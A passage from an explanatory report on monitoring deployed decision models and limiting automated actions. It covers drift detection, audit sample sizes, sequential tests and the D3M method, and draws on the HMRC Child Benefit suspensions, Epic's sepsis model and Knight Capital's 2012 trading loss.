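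Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. A separate article requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

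Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output critically, and planted errors still lowered their accuracy. A benefits office that trained its caseworkers and gave them an override button might meet the Act's wording and still fail to stop most wrongful suspensions. To find out, it would have to test how many of the system's mistakes its caseworkers catch.

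## Monitoring a model after deployment

Monitoring is the regular collection and analysis of data from a working system to find out whether it still performs as expected. It is needed because a test of a gate or its reviewers only shows how well they work at the time of the test. Benefit rules, claimants and data sources change afterwards, and a model that was good enough may stop being so within months. Because monitoring relies on patterns across many decisions, it usually detects a problem only after some people have been harmed.

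### Inputs, scores, errors and harm

The benefits office can monitor four things, which differ mainly in how soon the data arrive and how closely they relate to what happens to claimants.

| What the office monitors | Example | When it has the data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of claimants who are self-employed | Immediately | A change in which claimants are eligible |
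| Scores | The share of claims that the gate refers | Immediately | Errors that leave the scores unchanged |
| Errors on labelled cases | The share of audited decisions that were wrong | After an audit or appeal | A change in how serious the errors are |
| Harm | Rent arrears after a wrongful suspension | Weeks or months later | Harm to people who lose contact with the office |

A labelled case is one whose correct answer the office knows. For this section, suppose the office's software decides all 10,000 monthly claims and normally gets 500 (5%) wrong. If wrongful suspensions replaced some of the wrongful payments, harm could rise while the error rate stayed at 5%, as with Models A and B earlier.

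### Harmless drift and hidden drift

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Feature drift is a change in the inputs, P(X). Prediction drift is a change in the model's outputs, P(Ŷ). Concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(Y|X), as when a new rule makes some previously eligible claimants ineligible. Feature and prediction drift may be harmless, but concept drift usually makes a model less accurate and is hard to detect.

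The reason is clear from a formula for the error rate:

error rate = Σ P(x) × P(wrong | x)

The sum runs over every kind of claim, x. Input data show only the first factor, how common each kind of claim is. Suppose 10% of claimants are self-employed, and the software is wrong on 23% of their claims and 3% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is then 5%, which is the normal rate. The table shows what four changes would do.

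| Change | Do the inputs change? | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| More claims come from rural areas, where the software is equally accurate | Yes | 5% |
| The self-employed share falls from 10% to 2% | Yes | 3.4% |
| The self-employed share rises from 10% to 25% | Yes | 8% |
| New earnings rules raise the error rate on self-employed claims from 23% to 53% | No | 8% |

Monitoring the inputs could raise an alarm for the first three changes, though only one of them is harmful. It would miss the new earnings rules. Monitoring the scores would miss them too, because the model still gives the same inputs the same scores.

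Large samples make alarms about trivial changes more likely. If the self-employed share rose from 10% to 11% between two months with 10,000 claims each, the change would be statistically significant on a standard test but would add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. An office that tested 50 inputs separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would also get an average of two or three false alarms in every round. Leest and colleagues list the resulting alert fatigue among the main problems engineers report.

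Even a real change can have several causes. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. An alarm signals a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, the engineers need to repair the data feed. To tell these causes apart, they need outside information such as campaign dates and error logs.

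Outside information can also give the earliest warning of concept drift. The benefits office knows in advance when a new rule will take effect, so it can schedule extra audits for that week instead of waiting for errors to accumulate.

### The detection delay

Labelled cases can reveal concept drift, but the office needs enough of them to distinguish a real rise in errors from bad luck. Suppose that caseworkers audit 20 randomly chosen decisions a day and the error rate rises from 5% to 8%. The office wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard formula for the number of audits is

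n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the higher one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80% chances. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.08, the office needs 383 audits. It would expect about 19 errors at the normal rate and 31 at the higher one, and would raise an alarm at 27 or more.

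Collecting 383 audits takes about 19 days. In that time the software decides about 6,400 claims and makes about 190 more errors than usual. These extra errors would cost 950 units if they were all wrongful payments and 3,800 if they were all wrongful suspensions. The test would still miss about one in five increases in errors of this size.

| New error rate | Audits needed | Days at 20 audits a day | Extra errors in that time |
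|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,118 | 156 | 520 |
| 8% | 383 | 19 | 190 |
| 10% | 150 | 7.5 | 125 |

Halving the size of a rise in the error rate roughly quadruples the number of audits needed to detect it, so a small rise can cause more errors before the office detects it than a large one.

The office could audit 100 decisions a day and cut the delay to about four days. The additional 80 audits a day would cost 2,400 units a month, at 1 unit each. They would prevent about 150 errors, worth 750 to 3,000 units, each time the error rate rose to 8%. The office would do better to audit 20 decisions a day and increase the number after a warning sign, unless such rises in the error rate were frequent or consisted mostly of wrongful suspensions.

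These figures assume that each audit is finished on the day it starts. If each audit took three weeks, the delay would be about 40 days and the software would make about 400 extra errors.

The delay is longer still for a small group. If a group makes up 10% of claims, only about two of the 20 daily audits will concern its members, and the office would take about 190 days to detect a rise from 5% to 8% among them. The office can shorten the delay by auditing more of that group's claims, if it records who belongs to the group.

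### Testing every day

Managers are unlikely to wait 19 days to look at the results, but every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If the office ran a separate test on each day's audits, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days even if nothing had changed. If each test instead used all the audits so far, false alarms would accumulate more slowly because consecutive tests would share most of their data, but an office that kept testing this way would still be certain to get one eventually.

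Sequential tests remain valid however often someone checks the results. A simple one uses a running number that starts at 1. The office multiplies it by 1.6 (0.08/0.05) after each wrong decision and by 0.968 (0.92/0.95) after each correct one, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the true error rate is 5%, the number stays the same on average:

0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1

Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the number then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the office can check it after every audit for years with a total false-alarm chance of at most 5%. If the error rate were 8% from the start, the number would reach 20 after roughly 400 audits on average, or 20 days. Continuous checking therefore takes little extra time in this example, and it detects larger rises sooner.

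The simple test is slow to detect a rise that comes late, because the number shrinks while the model performs normally. After 100 days with an error rate of 5%, the number would typically be less than a millionth. If the error rate then rose to 8%, the number would take about another 105 days to reach the threshold of 20. The office can avoid this delay by resetting the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). However, the chance of a false alarm over the model's lifetime is then no longer limited to 5%, so the office has to choose a threshold based on how often it can tolerate false alarms.

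*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents sequential tests that target harmful drift. The method calculates an upper limit on the model's original error rate and a lower limit on its live error rate. It raises an alarm only if the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the user sets. Drift that doesn't increase errors can therefore trigger an alarm only by chance, and the user controls that chance.

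### Detecting deterioration without labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests need true labels, though these can arrive late. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) for organizations that have no labels for live cases. D3M relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models tend to agree on cases that resemble the training data. They may disagree on cases that the training data barely cover, where the deployed model is also more likely to be wrong.

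D3M first trains a neural network that turns each case into a set of numbers. A final layer then turns those numbers into a range of plausible logits for the case, instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model averages the label probabilities over this range and predicts the label with the highest average.

The second step measures how much disagreement is normal. The software takes a random batch of m cases from the same population as the training data and draws K sets of logits for them. Each set yields an alternative list of predictions. The software calculates the share of cases on which each list differs from the deployed model's predictions, and keeps the largest share:

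φ = max_k (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Here ȳᵢ is the deployed model's prediction for case i, and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in list k. The software repeats this for many batches to find the normal range of φ.

In the last step, the software calculates φ for a batch of live cases and raises an alarm if φ is among the highest normal values. The user sets the cut-off by choosing α, the false-alarm rate. Suppose α is 0.10 and 10% of the normal batches of 50 claims had a φ of 16% or more. A live batch in which one list differed from the deployed model on 11 of the 50 claims, or 22%, would set off the alarm. This step requires neither correct answers nor the training data, so a hospital could run it without keeping old patient records on the same device.

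Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which models are known to do worse on the new data. The first contains records of heart patients from different hospitals. The second, CIFAR-10.1, is a newly collected counterpart to the CIFAR-10 images. The third, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training after deployment. Each figure is the share of tests that detected the deterioration, averaged over 10 runs.

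| Data | Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart patients | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M did well on the lymph node images but was erratic on the heart records, where it detected harmful changes less often with 20 cases than with 10. With 50 heart records, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than other methods when batches are small and needs more careful tuning. If the setting that adds randomness to the alternative predictions is too high, D3M can detect every harmful change but also raise an alarm on every normal batch.

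The researchers used a fourth dataset, of hospital patients, to test whether D3M ignores harmless drift. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When they trained it on records from before 2018 and used it on later ones, its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods detected this. The paper gives the false-alarm rate in these hospital tests as 10% in the text but 5% in the captions.

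The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for a given input hasn't changed. D3M would therefore miss the new earnings rules in the earlier example, since the inputs, the predictions and the disagreement would all stay the same. The guarantees also apply to an idealized two-label version that searches every model that fits the training data, whereas D3M samples only some alternatives.

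Even the idealized version of D3M can't reliably detect some harmful changes, however many cases it has. It finds the most that an alternative model could disagree with the deployed model on new cases, and compares this to the maximum on old cases. If the deployed model was poorly trained, some alternative may already disagree with it on many old cases, and a harmful change elsewhere may not produce more disagreement than that. D3M would then detect the change about as rarely as it raises false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues mainly recommend starting with a more accurate model.

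Repeated testing causes false alarms here too. The benefits office receives about 333 claims a day, or nearly seven batches of 50. With α at 0.10, it would get a false alarm about every day and a half. It would therefore be better to use D3M to trigger extra audits than to shut down the model.

### Errors among cases that nobody investigates

Organizations often have labels only for the cases their model flagged, because their staff investigated only those. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the original example, the office's model flagged 725 claims, of which 240 were ineligible, and missed 60 ineligible claims among the other 9,275. If a new type of fraud raised the number of missed claims from 60 to 260, caseworkers would still find 240 ineligible claims among the 725 flagged. The office's records would show no change, even though the model would now be missing 52%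 of ineligible claims instead of 20%.

Random audits of unflagged claims can reveal this. Suppose the office audits 200 of them and raises an alarm if at least four are ineligible. There is about a 4% chance of a false alarm at the old rate and an 81% chance of detecting the new one. At 20 a day, the audits take 10 days.

The office can also use random audits to estimate how many ineligible claims it misses. If it audits 2% of unflagged claims, each ineligible one it finds represents about 50, so finding two would suggest that the model missed about 100. But with so few cases, the true number could plausibly be between about 12 and 360.

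Auditors shouldn't see the model's answer, just as DWP's staff don't see the risk rating on the low-risk requests they check. Appeals also provide labels, but not for wrongful payments.

A confidence gate creates a similar gap because caseworkers label only the claims it refers to them. These tend to be the harder claims, so the office also needs to audit a random sample of the claims the software decides.

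### Outcomes that the model changes

Even complete records can give a wrong picture of a model's accuracy if people act on its predictions. Suppose 100 hospital patients each have a 40% risk of a complication without treatment, and a model correctly gives each a score of 0.40. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, so about 20 patients have the complication instead of about 40. The model would then appear to overestimate the risk. If engineers lowered the scores to 0.20, doctors might stop treating these patients, and the number of complications would return to about 40.

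*Monitoring Machine Learning (ML)-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Confounding Medical Interventions* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines how to monitor a model when treatment changes the outcomes it predicts. Judging the model only on untreated patients can be unreliable because most of them have low scores and doctors' trust in the model may change over time. The paper shows that monitoring can still work if the hospital accounts for patients' characteristics and one of two conditions holds. Either treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk without treatment, or any difference in that risk stays constant over time. In simulations, too much trust in a model could delay the detection of its decline.

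The benefits office's response to a flagged claim can make the model look less or more accurate than it is. If the office writes to flagged claimants, some may correct their records before a caseworker looks, and the model's correct warnings will look like false positives. If it suspends payments, some eligible claimants may give up, and the office may record their closed claims as confirmed fraud. To measure these effects, the office could randomly choose a few claims that the software would have suspended, keep paying them without contacting the claimants, and investigate. A hospital can't ethically run the same kind of test by withholding an effective treatment.

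A model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why organizations need to test models on their own cases. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, included the model in its software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

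Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the model used data such as orders for tests and drugs, which can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's model did little better than that 2021 result when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as chance, so much of what it appeared to predict was sepsis that doctors already suspected.

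Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT, a health news site, reported that the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Both Michigan studies tested the original version, so hospitals can't assume that the revised one has the same faults or that Epic has fixed them.

### What organizations monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring systems in real use, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. The sources most often covered operational performance (such as speed, cost and software errors), feature drift, safety and prediction drift. Only two covered concept drift, but this may overstate the gap because more of them covered predictive performance, which falls when concept drift causes errors. Tracking predictive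 performance directly requires labels, which often arrive late or not at all.

The review divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps taken by AI agents, the computing infrastructure, and the application in which people use the results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. This isn't always a fault, since a system without AI agents has only four layers. Narrow coverage still matters because an error can start in one layer and show up in another. For example, a faulty data feed might first appear as a rise in appeals.

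There is little evidence that monitoring works. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. One vendor reports that its tool has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, which shows that customers use the tool but not how many failures it catches. Naveed and colleagues also found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and the investigation of causes.

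*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review with many of the same authors, covered 136 papers. It found that accuracy and drift received much more attention and had more mature tools than responsible use, which includes fairness.

In March 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a broader survey of the difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than 10 federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and its large-scale effects on people.

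Workshop participants said that monitoring lacks trusted standards and has too few reliable labelled datasets, and that it is unclear how to choose baselines and alarm thresholds. They also mentioned cost, competitive pressure to release products quickly, and the risk that monitoring logs could expose private information. Questions about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research. Rao and colleagues suggest that this area may be understudied, and the gaps they list include feedback loops between people and AI. The report focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other models. It collects expert opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

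One participant said it was unclear what organizations planned to do when they detected an anomaly. Earlier detection won't protect claimants if the benefits office's software keeps suspending them while managers discuss the alarm.

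## Limits on the number, speed and permanence of automated actions

An office that restricts what its software may do can limit the damage from a faulty model before anyone knows about the fault. The restrictions also apply to correct actions, so they have drawbacks even when the model works.

| Control | What triggers it | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Action cap | The number or total value of actions reaches a fixed limit | Wrong actions below the limit |
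| Staged rollout | The office plans to increase the number of cases | Faults that affect only rare groups, or that appear only at full scale |
| Delay | The software chooses a harmful action | Losses during the delay, and harm to people who miss the notice |
| Reversible first step | The software chooses an action that is hard to undo | Harm while the temporary step lasts |
| Second data source | The software proposes a severe action | Mistakes that both sources share, and cases that the second source doesn't cover |
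| Automatic stop | A count, loss or alarm crosses a threshold | Harm from actions already taken |
| Fallback | Another control stops the model | Mistakes in the simpler procedure |

### Action caps

Suppose that the benefits office's software suspends every claim scoring above 0.80 without review. In the example month, it suspends 120 claims, or 4 a day. A corrupted data feed then raises suspensions to 2,500 a month, or about 83 a day. The number of people affected depends on how long the fault lasts:

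actions before the stop = actions per day × days to detection

If the office takes 19 days to notice the fault, as it did with a smaller rise in errors in the monitoring example, the software suspends about 1,580 claims. A cap of 20 suspensions a day would limit the total to 380. Random audits should reveal a fault this large within a day or two, unless each audit takes weeks. Even after the office notices the fault, the software continues to suspend claims until someone stops it.

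The cap can also shorten the delay. At 83 suspensions a day, the software would reach a cap of 20 about six hours into the first day. If reaching the cap alerts a manager who stops the software until she finds the cause, the fault affects 20 people.

The office can choose a cap by looking at how much the daily count normally varies. If suspensions occur independently and average 4 a day, more than 10 will occur on about one day a year. A cap of 10 would therefore rarely interfere with normal work and would allow at most 190 suspensions in 19 days. Real counts vary more than this if claims arrive in batches, so past records are a better guide than this calculation.

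A cap on daily suspensions set near the normal number would not catch a fault that changes who loses their benefit but not how many people do. If all 4 daily suspensions were wrongful, 76 people would lose their benefit in 19 days.

The surge could also be real, for example if a criminal group had submitted thousands of false claims. The cap of 20 would then hold back about 1,200 correct suspensions over the 19 days, and at 5 units for each wrongful payment, the office would lose about 6,000 units. If the surge came from a fault, the same cap would prevent about 1,200 wrongful suspensions, worth 24,000 units. On these figures, the cap is worthwhile if the chance that a surge comes from a fault is more than one in five. The office could instead send the excess claims to caseworkers at 1 unit each, but 63 extra reviews a day would soon create a backlog.

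### The UK's Child Benefit checks

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most people who move abroad lose their entitlement, but HMRC relies on them to report the move. In 2024 it began using airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for unreported moves. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

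The checks used data matching, not a learned model. The Home Office compared claimants' details with travel records and identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, suspended payments. The case is still relevant to automated systems because staff suspended payments as soon as they opened an enquiry, before asking claimants for evidence.

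HMRC knew that the travel data couldn't prove where someone lived. Airlines submit passengers' details before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left the country. The matching also covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff looked up the matches in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages. They removed 12% of the matches because the claimants still appeared to have a job in the UK. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

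In the full rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. By late October it had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. The table shows the outcomes as of April 2026.

| Outcome | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
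| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 527 claimants cleared in the pilot made up 12% of all the matches the Home Office returned, and 13% of those HMRC investigated after other routine checks.

In the pilot, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants without warning, 39% of all those whose payments it suspended. HMRC nevertheless took the high share of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments immediately. In the rollout, at least 59% of the people whose payments it suspended were eligible.

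The two stages aren't fully comparable because, during the rollout, HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. HMRC believes this explains the lower share of ineligible claims. The National Audit Office agrees that the change probably made eligibility easier to confirm.

HMRC told the auditors that it moved the PAYE check mainly because of staffing. It had planned to use experienced tax credit staff, but they weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that the purpose was "to streamline the process". By the end of October, HMRC had trained the temporary staff to do a simplified version of the check, which suggests it could have done so before the rollout.

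Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC also replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one for people who had travelled to most European countries, and didn't test it first. The travel data also changed by accident, covering five years instead of one. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question claims for children born after the supposed absence.

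### Why the staged rollout didn't limit the damage

A pilot is the first stage of a staged rollout, and its results apply only to the process it tested. The auditors' weekly figures show that HMRC's expansion after the pilot was also gradual.

| Week beginning | New enquiries a week | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 8 September | 219–431 | 1,999 |
| 15 September to 6 October | 1,438–4,024 | 13,588 |
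| 13 October | 4,599 | 18,187 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 23,427 |
| 27 October | 743 | 24,170 |

The totals include about 370 enquiries that HMRC opened at the end of October without suspending payments.

HMRC could have discovered the problem from the small first stage if it had waited for the results. Claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC didn't begin deciding cases until October, according to a letter from its chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). But HMRC had already increased the weekly number of enquiries in mid-September. By then it also had call data. In the week of 11 August, calls from claimants equalled 10% of active enquiries, not far below the 13% in mid-October. However, HMRC had no direct measures of claimants' experience, and it expected calls to increase as it opened more enquiries.

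HMRC realized around mid-October that it needed to act, but the following week was its busiest, with 5,240 new enquiries. More than a fifth of all suspensions came after it had noticed the problem, and an automatic stop could have prevented them.

If HMRC had kept to its early average of about 285 enquiries a week until the end of October, it would have opened about 4,000. A cap of 50 a week would have limited the total to 700. With fewer calls and less press coverage, however, HMRC might have taken longer to notice the problem. A slow rollout therefore needs deliberate checks on its early cases, such as telephoning a sample of claimants.

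Small stages can also miss faults that affect small groups. Some people in Northern Ireland fly out from a UK airport, return through Dublin and cross the land border, so the Home Office has no record of their return. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reported that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal this problem.

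The rollout figures cast doubt on that explanation. Marks reports that 744 (90%) of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. At that rate, about 126 of the 140 pilot cases would have been eligible, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate of 46%. If the pilot cases were similar to the later ones, a breakdown by region would have shown the difference clearly.

### How many families wrongly lost payments

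Published counts range from "over 8,000" to about 17,000. The higher figure dates from January 2026, when Marks told MPs that HMRC had restored payments to 17,048 claimants by the end of December. HMRC later found that its data had wrongly included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March. In his September letter, Marks wrote that 12,800 claimants had been confirmed as eligible by December.

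The lower figure comes from a National Audit Office press release. It appears to cover the 8,829 claimants in the earlier table whom HMRC confirmed as eligible in another way, but not the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the late PAYE check. The two groups total 14,156.

Marks gives the latest count, for 27 July 2026, as about 14,400 eligible claimants, 9,300 ineligible and 100 undecided. The true number of eligible claimants could be slightly lower, because some ineligible people may have passed telephone confirmation. It could also be higher, because some of the people whose payments HMRC ended for not replying may have been eligible. The number HMRC classed as ineligible has already fallen from 9,600 to 9,300 as claimants asked it to reconsider.

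HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years. Marks now expects savings to fall short of the £350 million that the government published in its 2024 budget. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. That total is a poor measure of the harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress.

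### A second source, notice and reversible steps

The late PAYE check cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible claimants, or 38%. An upfront check would probably have spared at least these people from suspension, but most of the others would still have lost payments. PAYE relies on employers reporting wages, so it doesn't cover parents who are self-employed or have no job.

HMRC used a second source, PAYE, to clear people, so anyone without a UK job remained under suspicion. An office could instead require a second source to confirm the suspicion before it takes a severe action. This protects people who are missing from the second source, but it also lets more ineligible claims through. The sources must also make different mistakes, because two databases that draw on airline bookings would both list a cancelled trip. HMRC has looked at other data, including border entry records and data from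 credit reference agencies, but hasn't found another source that reliably improves its assessments.

Advance notice would have protected more of the eligible claimants. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it began giving people a month to reply before suspending payments. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends their payments and gives them another month to respond before it makes a final decision.

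The cost of that first month is small compared with the savings. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month. If HMRC had given the 9,300 ineligible claimants an extra month of payments for one child each, it would have paid about £1.1 million, or 2% of the £60 million it saved. For two children each, it would have paid about £1.8 million. HMRC could also have tried to recover the money.

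Suspending a claim is easier to reverse than ending it, and HMRC backdated the payments it restored. But backdated money doesn't undo the stress of suddenly losing income, or any missed rent or late fees. A letter is easier to reverse than a suspension, but it protects only people who receive it and can respond. Advice groups warned that HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Delay is also a poor control when the action is urgent, such as blocking a fraudulent bank transfer that nobody can recover later.

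For the second rollout, HMRC also restored the upfront PAYE check, added ferry and rail data, excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and shortened the forms. It capped new enquiries at 50 a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. HMRC raised the cap to 100 in late April.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, so it must have been opening well over 100 a week by then. It had closed only about 650, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. That share may change, since in the first rollout HMRC usually confirmed eligible claims sooner than ineligible ones. HMRC has again expanded before getting most of the results, though the notice period makes a mistake less harmful this time.

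### Pre-set limits in trading

Automated trading can cause large losses within minutes, and US regulators require brokers to set limits in advance. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker with direct access to the market to have controls designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

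Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of trading in listed US shares, broke this rule in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how. Knight installed new software on its order router, the system that sends orders to the market, over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a switch that had once activated this code. The old code divided each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and hadn't retested the code, so it no longer stopped at that point.

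On 1 August 2012, this server processed 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, leaving Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. On average, the positions grew fast enough to reach that limit in about one second. Staff had to watch positions on a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

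Installing the software in stages didn't help, because the orders that activated the old code didn't arrive until 1 August. A staged rollout has to gradually increase the number of live cases as well as the number of machines with the new software.

Limits can fail even when exceeding them triggers a stop. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists problems found at firms. Some set limits that were unreasonable for their business. Some had inadequate rules for changing limits during the day, including for ensuring that temporary changes expired. Others relied on separate controls without considering their combined effect. A benefits office could make the same mistakes. For example, if five regional teams each had a cap of 20 suspensions a day, a national fault could cause 100 a day without any team exceeding its cap.

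### When stopping does harm

After a stop, the office needs another way to handle claims. In the example month, paying everybody leads to a loss of 1,500 units, compared with 1,100 when the software suspends claims above 0.80. This fallback therefore adds about 13 units of loss a day while the model works normally. Holding every payment until a caseworker has checked the claim would stop payments to 9,700 eligible claimants. If each hold did as much harm as a wrongful suspension, the loss would be 194,000 units. An instruction to "stop the system" could mean either fallback, so the office has to decide in advance which actions will stop and which will continue.

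Paying everybody can harm claimants as well as taxpayers. Someone paid by mistake for months may later have to repay the money, and some families in the HMRC case reported distress over repayment demands. If the fallback is predictable, fraudsters could try to trigger it by flooding the office with suspicious claims. The office can reduce both risks by limiting how long the fallback lasts and checking a random sample of claims in the meantime.

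Switching off an alarm system stops its correct warnings as well as its false ones. A hospital that switched off Epic's original sepsis model might lose little, since doctors already suspected much of the sepsis it flagged. A hospital that switched off a more useful model would need a fallback, such as scheduled checks of temperature, pulse and breathing. This fallback works only if the ward has enough nurses for the extra checks and they have kept in practice.

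False alarms make automatic stops disruptive. If each of D3M's false alarms, about one every day and a half, stopped the software for a day, the office would spend about 40% of its time on the fallback. The office could instead have a weak signal like this lower the cap, and stop the software only on stronger evidence, such as a daily count far outside the normal range.

Stopping automated actions also leaves the earlier ones in place. When HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025, 20,800 were still open. It had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting for a decision in the new year. An office can correct errors faster if it records every action, the data behind it and the software version, so that it can find all the cases a fault affected and reverse them together.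 HMRC did something similar when it used the late PAYE check to restore 5,327 payments automatically. It couldn't tell the auditors eligible families' average wait because it had no data on how long each reinstatement took.

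## Controls against privacy violations

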